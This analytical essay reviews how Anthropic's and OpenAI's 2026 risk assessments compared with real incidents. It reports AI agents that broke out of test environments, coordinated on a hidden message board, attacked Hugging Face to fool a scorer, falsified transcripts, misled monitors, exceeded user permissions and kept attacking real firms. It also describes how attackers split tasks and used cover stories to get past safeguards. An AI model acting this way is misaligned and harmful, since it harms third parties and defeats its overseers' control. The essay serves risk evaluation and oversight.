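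The distinction affects what a company has to do next. If Anthropic had underestimated the model's knowledge of biology, it would have needed new capability tests and perhaps stronger safeguards for every user. Because the problem was a filter that had been switched off, Anthropic could turn it on and leave the capability assessment unchanged. It also had to review earlier conversations, since repairing a safeguard protects only future ones.

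This was more than a technical fault, because a model without safeguards was available to tens of thousands of people for eleven months and nobody responsible for the Risk Report knew. Anthropic rightly wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An assessment that depends on safeguards needs evidence that they are running everywhere, and testing them only where they are known to run does not provide that evidence.

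### Why the misalignment rating rose

The August report also raised the misalignment rating from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests. But Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and attributed the higher rating to uncertainty.

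Uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a risk estimate. Suppose that an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and that if the argument is mistaken the chance is 1 in 100. Someone who is 90% confident in the argument should put the overall chance at

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

which is about 11 times the argument's own figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Learning that one's reasoning is less reliable than one thought can therefore change the estimate as much as learning something new about the model.

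The incidents may have changed more than Anthropic's confidence. The August argument has eight main claims, including that models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably catch and stop most harmful behaviour. Incidents that Anthropic failed to notice at the time are direct evidence against the last claim. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic found its incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records.

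Mowshowitz also points out that the total risk cannot be "very low" if the report's own claims are right. One of its eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly corrupting the training data, is "low", and the total includes this risk. Anthropic may have used the word loosely in that claim. If it used the word strictly, it did not need to appeal to uncertainty to rate the total risk as low.

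Anthropic revealed in its August report that its staff had disagreed about raising the rating. The report included an unusual review by a copy of Mythos 5, which the company gave access to internal messages, documents and code so that it could check the draft. The 24-minute review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

The Next Web reports that the review was mostly favourable but made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record justified. A mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account. The company called the criticisms fair but published without addressing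 the first two in more detail because it lacked time.

A model's review of its own safety assessment offers little reassurance, and Mythos 5 acknowledged the conflict of interest. Its criticisms are more useful than its praise because Anthropic could check them and accepted them. The leaked evaluations in particular weaken Anthropic's evidence that hidden misalignment is unlikely.

### When the threshold changes too

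Risk ratings are harder to compare over time when the definitions change. Anthropic's old threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was whether AI could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The new threshold is whether AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in August that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give significant help to relevant attackers. On a natural reading, the models may well have met the old threshold.

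One argument for the change is that the old wording could have applied to systems that add little danger, since even a textbook can significantly help someone. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules when they have good evidence. But he objects that a threshold loses its purpose if the company rewrites it when a model comes close, because the idea was to agree in advance on what would trigger action. He also worries that a narrow focus on replacing experts leaves out other ways AI could help.

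Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated research. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products. Anthropic judged that its research had become significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests were again saturated. On one measure of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use and had not run the full set of pre-release tests on it.

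### Reviews and revisions since August

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth cybersecurity incident, which its first search of old test records had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. An outside review by METR helped expose the error, because Anthropic came across the missing records while preparing files for it.

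METR has since reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Such a review can find faults in the report's reasoning but is unlikely to discover that a filter is switched off. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

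In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR received extensive private data for the review, and Anthropic could only redact non-public information. In the spring, METR had also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion while disputing part of the argument for it. The new disagreement is more serious, because a company that misses an early warning may not prepare for the next model soon enough.

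Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

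## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, 2026. Within four days, agents running on that model and on an unreleased one had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. The breach is therefore an unplanned check on the risk assessment OpenAI had just published.

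### What OpenAI had concluded about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on the most severe risks. A model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes an important obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the top level, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

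In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical. Its main evidence against Critical was a test in which Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. UK AISI found that Sol finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real one. OpenAI warned that all such tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, because longer runs or "novel interactions" might reveal more.

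OpenAI was less reassuring about Sol's tendencies. In coding work inside the company, Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Once, when it couldn't find three virtual machines a user had asked it to delete, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. Another time, it used stored credentials without the user's permission. METR did not trust its own measurement of Sol's abilities because it caught the model cheating so often. When UK AISI gave Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. OpenAI attributed much of this to Sol's greater persistence and wrote that misbehaviour in coding work was still rare in absolute terms.

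### From the first warning to the public admission

The test that led to the breach was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the company relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

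| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent left a note on an internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon left notes of their own. |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed such access and the exchange of notes. |
| June 26–27 | Agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator control of the internal service. An alert led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that they need not stop it. |
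| July 4–5 | The agents' activity made the service crash. Staff discovered the takeover and shut the service down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt service. |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. |
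| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19–20 | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems led staff to evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models. |

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the attack, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. It says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But the June 27 responders had already linked the board to ExploitGym, so the company had the information and failed to pass it on. These earlier events were near misses in the ordinary sense of the term. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The European Commission has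 since reacted to the breach, and California has filed a lawsuit over it.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. They were supposed to be working in isolation, but they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that it was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

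METR also corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI (2026) had said in its July 21 statement that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

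OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. This appears to conflict with the system card, where OpenAI wrote that a judge confirms that each ExploitGym solution used the intended flaw. OpenAI may have used a different scorer for the published results, but it did not explain the difference in either of its August accounts. If it scored the published results without the check, cheating could have inflated them. That would be a fault of internal validity, and it would have made the models look more capable at hacking than they were.

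METR's numbers are approximate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13, and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that unexplained redactions did not affect its conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' prompt. Without the prompt, readers can't tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

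### What the breach shows about the July assessment

OpenAI's strongest defence is that the test conditions differed from those of the public product. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review used with released models. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

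These results matter because the July assessment was about a model with its safeguards on. But OpenAI obtained them after it knew what the attack looked like, and it calls some of the experiments preliminary. They show that the safeguards can catch this attack, which is weaker evidence that they would catch a future one.

It is also unclear how much protection a hundredfold reduction gives when agents can share what they learn. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

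1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%.

If the agents can't communicate, one or two will probably get out, but if they can, one agent's discovery may release them all. Cutting each agent's chance of getting out a hundredfold lowers the chance that any do from 70% to about 1.2%, but it returns to 70% if the company then runs 120,000 agents. The weighted sum Σ p(x)m(x) gives the average failure rate in a fixed set of conditions, but here one agent's failure changed the conditions for the others, which a test of single agents would not have revealed.

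OpenAI's other main argument is that an unreleased model did most of the damage. That model, a research prototype the company never intended to release, was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. According to the technical report, it carried out the main sequence of attacks, while GPT-5.6 agents played a smaller part. One of them repeated another agent's attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Two others retrieved private data.

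Sol's part in the breach therefore shows that copies of a model already on the market would join an attack on a real company with their safeguards off, but not that Sol could have broken into Hugging Face alone. Critics can fairly say that the released model has the same tendency and that only the safeguards restrain it.

The system card had described this tendency. Sol's unauthorised use of credentials, its cheating and its behaviour on UK AISI's impossible task all resemble what happened in July, but on a smaller scale. So OpenAI was right about the direction of the change from GPT-5.5. But it based its statement that misbehaviour was rare on coding work, and the breach arose in a very different context. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that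 agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

Agents can misbehave rarely on average but very often when they keep trying indefinitely and have no legitimate way to succeed. The breach therefore weakens OpenAI's reassurance about how Sol tends to behave more than its rating of Sol's hacking ability.

The July assessment also left out the main attacker, because it covered only the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI was releasing. Better measurement of Sol would not have closed this gap. An assessment written to justify a release can be correct in every detail and still omit the developer's most dangerous model.

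### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

Four days after OpenAI's admission, several AI safety advocates argued that the company had crossed its own red line. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three of them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the internal model appeared to meet the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that a "plain reading" of the policy supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

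The definition based on unknown flaws is hard to apply. The agents found several such flaws, but in a few systems, which may not count as "many". It is also unclear, as Johnson conceded, whether those flaws covered "all severity levels", as the policy requires.

The definition based on a new kind of attack fits much better. The agents had a broad goal, chose Hugging Face themselves and worked out how to break in. OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the policy's wording. This is a strong case that the internal model was Critical, but the case for Sol is much weaker because it mostly followed others.

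If a company runs thousands of copies of a model at once, what the copies can do together is surely part of what the model can do. This attack is therefore relevant to the policy's rating of a single model, even though hundreds of agents took part.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On July 28 the company added that it would take the matter to its safety committees under the Preparedness Framework once the review was complete. The report, which OpenAI published on August 26, contained no ruling on whether the internal model had reached the Critical threshold.

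OpenAI did apply the threshold to another model. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its next major model. It said that Astra had played no part in exploiting Hugging Face and that OpenAI had assessed Sol as High. The technical report later reported that another model in Astra's family had regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal service on July 19.

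OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model labeled Critical, regardless of plans to release it, and Nolan reports that the company had promised to halt development until it had specified them. OpenAI took much the same step without applying the label when it stopped all training and use of the internal model on July 25. A ruling on whether the model was Critical would still be useful, because outsiders would then know how OpenAI will treat the next model that does something similar.

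Critics also cite a part of the framework that doesn't depend on the definition of Critical. It calls for protection against misaligned behaviour when a company uses a High model internally on a large scale. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of omitting this protection for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson argues that the models behind the breach clearly had it, since they operated for days. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the breach.

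### Did OpenAI revise its published assessment?

OpenAI did not change Sol's cybersecurity rating after the breach. As of August 25, the GPT-5.6 system card still rated Sol High and did not mention the breach, although OpenAI had added results on another subject on August 3. OpenAI also released an updated version of Sol in ChatGPT in August and again rated it High.

Keeping the rating is defensible, because what Sol did in July meets neither definition of Critical, but leaving the breach out of the card is harder to defend. Someone who checked the card in late August to learn whether Sol exceeds its instructions would have read about the virtual machines it wrongly cleaned up, but not about its part in an attack on another company. OpenAI could have added a paragraph about the breach and explained why it kept the rating.

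### Anthropic rereads its old tests

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had broken into real organisations' systems.

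- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.
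- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It thought the models had attacked real systems mostly because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

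By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of this explanation. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the old transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the attack, though the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that both this bias and its recklessness were misalignment.

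When researchers restarted the internal research model's run, it continued the attack in most of the repetitions. Its original decision to stop is therefore less reassuring, since it may have been due to chance.

Anthropic was right that the incidents would probably not have happened in a properly isolated environment. But they were not purely operational failures, because poor isolation explains how the agents gained access and not why they misused it.

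### How old records can change a conclusion

The transcript of a hacking exercise records every step the model took, while the score records only whether it found the flag. If nobody checks whether any of those steps involved a real company, an incident can go unnoticed for months. The first three incidents date back as far as April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either.

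Before the review, the belief that Anthropic's tests had harmed no outsiders rested on the absence of any reports of harm. That absence is good evidence only if someone would have noticed the harm. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a model had attacked a real system, and that routine checks would have caught such an attack one time in ten. The absence of reports then lowers the probability only to about 18%. If the checks would have caught it nine times in ten, the probability falls to about 2%. Rereading the existing records specifically for attacks on real systems makes detection much more likely, without any new test.

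One recorded attack refutes the claim that no test ever harmed an outsider. A search that finds no attacks supports the claim only as far as the search is reliable, and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January.

Old records can also show that a failure rate was low because few runs put models in the situation where they often fail. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never gave a model both an open connection and a reason to use it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

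OpenAI also reviewed its records of models' reasoning during training. It found that probing of its infrastructure and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. These records predated the July tests, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight to find these behaviours, so the finding doesn't show that its earlier monitors would have recognised the pattern.

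A model's reasoning and transcripts can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Reviewers should therefore use independent logs to check what a model did, rather than rely on its own account.

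### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, not only before release. The announcement does not specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether a model meets the requirement.

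OpenAI's new rules require it to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the on-call team of June 27 would have found it much harder to justify letting the test continue.

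Other changes deal with the causes of the breach. OpenAI is training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is also extending alignment tests to models it uses only internally, which should help close the gap that left the main attacker out of the July assessment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework and says the new measures are not simply a reaction to the breach. A clearer definition of Critical would be welcome, but a rewrite could make it harder to settle whether the July models had met the old definition.

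## Misuse tests compared with real misuse: biology and cyberattacks

The breach of Hugging Face did not require a malicious user, but many tests of dangerous abilities address the risk that people will deliberately use a released model to do harm. Evidence from outside those tests can raise or lower estimates of this risk. In biology, a laboratory trial published in February 2026 suggested that written tests had exaggerated how much models help beginners. In computer security, attackers put models to use faster and on a larger scale than Anthropic had expected.

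Researchers often call the help a model gives its users "uplift", but they use the word in several senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends instead specifying the AI system, the outcome, the people, and what the comparison is.

### Written tests and the safeguards of 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why an experiment failed and how to fix it. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, gave parts of it to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

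Until then, companies could argue that a model worse than experts at such questions was unlikely to help a beginner make a weapon. Once models scored high, companies could no longer argue this, but the scores did not prove that the models were likely to help. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft and catastrophic misuse, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, but its policy required them unless it could show that the model was far enough below the danger threshold, which it could no longer do. OpenAI and Google also tightened their safeguards that year.

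Some written tests were less alarming. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. But on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. Both tests are meant to measure troubleshooting, so a company's conclusion could depend on which one it trusted more.

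### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do real laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

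Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the three middle tasks.

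Very few did. The table compares the results with the researchers' assumptions when planning the trial and with forecasts from a separate survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments).

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
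| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

The trial does not rule out that models were useful. There were so few successes that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that the forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

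The trial is much better evidence that the work is hard. Forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people with models to finish, and four did. Even allowing for chance, a true completion rate above roughly 13% is unlikely for people like these. The forecasters were clearly wrong about the completion rate, though perhaps not about the ratio.

Some results also suggested that the models helped a little. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Participants with models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but its range includes both no effect and a large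 one.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the forecasting survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to a co-author of the trial, writing for METR, the result surprised most of them, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

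Another experiment from February 2026 helps to locate the problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, but on written and coding tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for those without. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. (The study calls this "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold.)

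So models can help novices a great deal on written tests but much less in the lab. Even on written tests, novices don't get the full benefit of a model's ability. The latest models score 55–61% on the virology test when they answer alone, about twice what novices scored with a model's help. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models, but it fits the medical study by Bean and colleagues, where people also did worse with models than the models did alone.

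Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some participants also made little use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped much.

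A second explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if beginners need to see how to keep a sample clean.

But the models also gave bad advice. In the DNA task, they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right things. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND jointly analysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that the models had frequently been wrong, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

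If beginners failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, better answers from newer models would change little. But if they failed mainly because of wrong answers, the trial's result could quickly go out of date.

### Older models and novice users

Critics object that the trial tested old models on people who were unlikely to succeed anyway. They have good evidence for the first point, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. This doesn't show that beginners would now finish the work, because they would still have to understand the advice and be able to carry it out. But it makes the 2025 result a poor basis for reassurance about models released in late 2026.

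A model's knowledge may be more useful to a trained scientist, who can spot a wrong answer and already has the practical skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, notes that the size of the effect may depend on the user's expertise and on the tools built around the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

The trial may also have overstated what a beginner could do in real life. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which someone acting in secret would have to obtain. But they could not ask another person for help or study outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks.

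Newer work has improved on parts of this design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) describes a study with 527 teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The study compared a frontier model against internet access before the model's release, which addresses the complaint that such evidence always arrives too late. For hands-on laboratory work, though, the September review still cites the trial of 153 novices and calls the evidence mixed.

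Timing is an obstacle, since METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Its co-author proposes running such a trial about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper written tests. This is sensible for models that a company can restrict later, but it would not help with a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them.

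### The espionage campaign of 2025

Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, and an agent that can find a flaw in a test system can often use the same tools on a real one. One would therefore expect hacking tests to predict real use better than written biology tests predict laboratory work.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

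The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They chose the targets and approved the major steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

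Some outside security researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. They also objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that others could use to look for traces of it. Both complaints are fair. Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. An agent can make thousands of routine requests while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether an attack succeeds. A lower figure would mean that Claude did less of the work, but not that the intrusions never happened.

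When Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November, it wrote that its own evaluations had also shown models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had predicted further growth. This doesn't establish that the tests gave a warning before the attacks began. Anthropic was struck by how quickly attackers had used these abilities at scale. A test of ability can't predict that speed, because it depends on who wants to attack, how much effort they put into building tools, and whether the safeguards stop them.

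The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by saying that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and by dividing each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. A developer who tests refusals by asking for a complete attack would not learn how often the model helps with the pieces. In a later case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the same person split the work across smaller sessions.

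Real use also showed that Claude often exaggerated its findings during attacks and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its claims, which made the operation less efficient.

### Evidence of misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides much stronger evidence that attackers use its models. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

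One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products began to detect the group's malware, AI agents automatically rewrote it until it evaded detection. In one intrusion, the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July, which partly corroborates Anthropic's account.

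Other attackers had far fewer resources. A lone French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records, some including political opinions, from a political campaign platform. Suspected members of an extortion group took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases fit that conclusion, but Anthropic could not observe what the same people would have achieved without AI.

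The company found no use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in these cyberattacks. It credits the models' safeguards and may well be right, but attackers using those models might also have been better at avoiding detection.

The report's five biology cases are harder to interpret because they involved working scientists using Claude for research that could produce medical knowledge or make a dangerous organism or toxin more dangerous. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. In one case, the filters had limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another, its recent Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour.

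These users are very different from the novices in the laboratory trial. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this with confidence about its current models. The novice trial can't show whether current models could give such users that help. It also couldn't have revealed the switched-off filters that led Anthropic to raise its February 2026 estimate of biological risk.

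### Counting banned accounts

Individual cases show what has happened, but a count is needed to show how common it is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

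Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. One can work out how much better it would have to be to explain all of it. Let q be the true share of risky accounts among all malicious ones. Let d₁ be the chance that a risky account ends up in the data, and d₀ the chance for a less risky one. Then

observed odds = [q / (1 − q)] × (d₁ / d₀).

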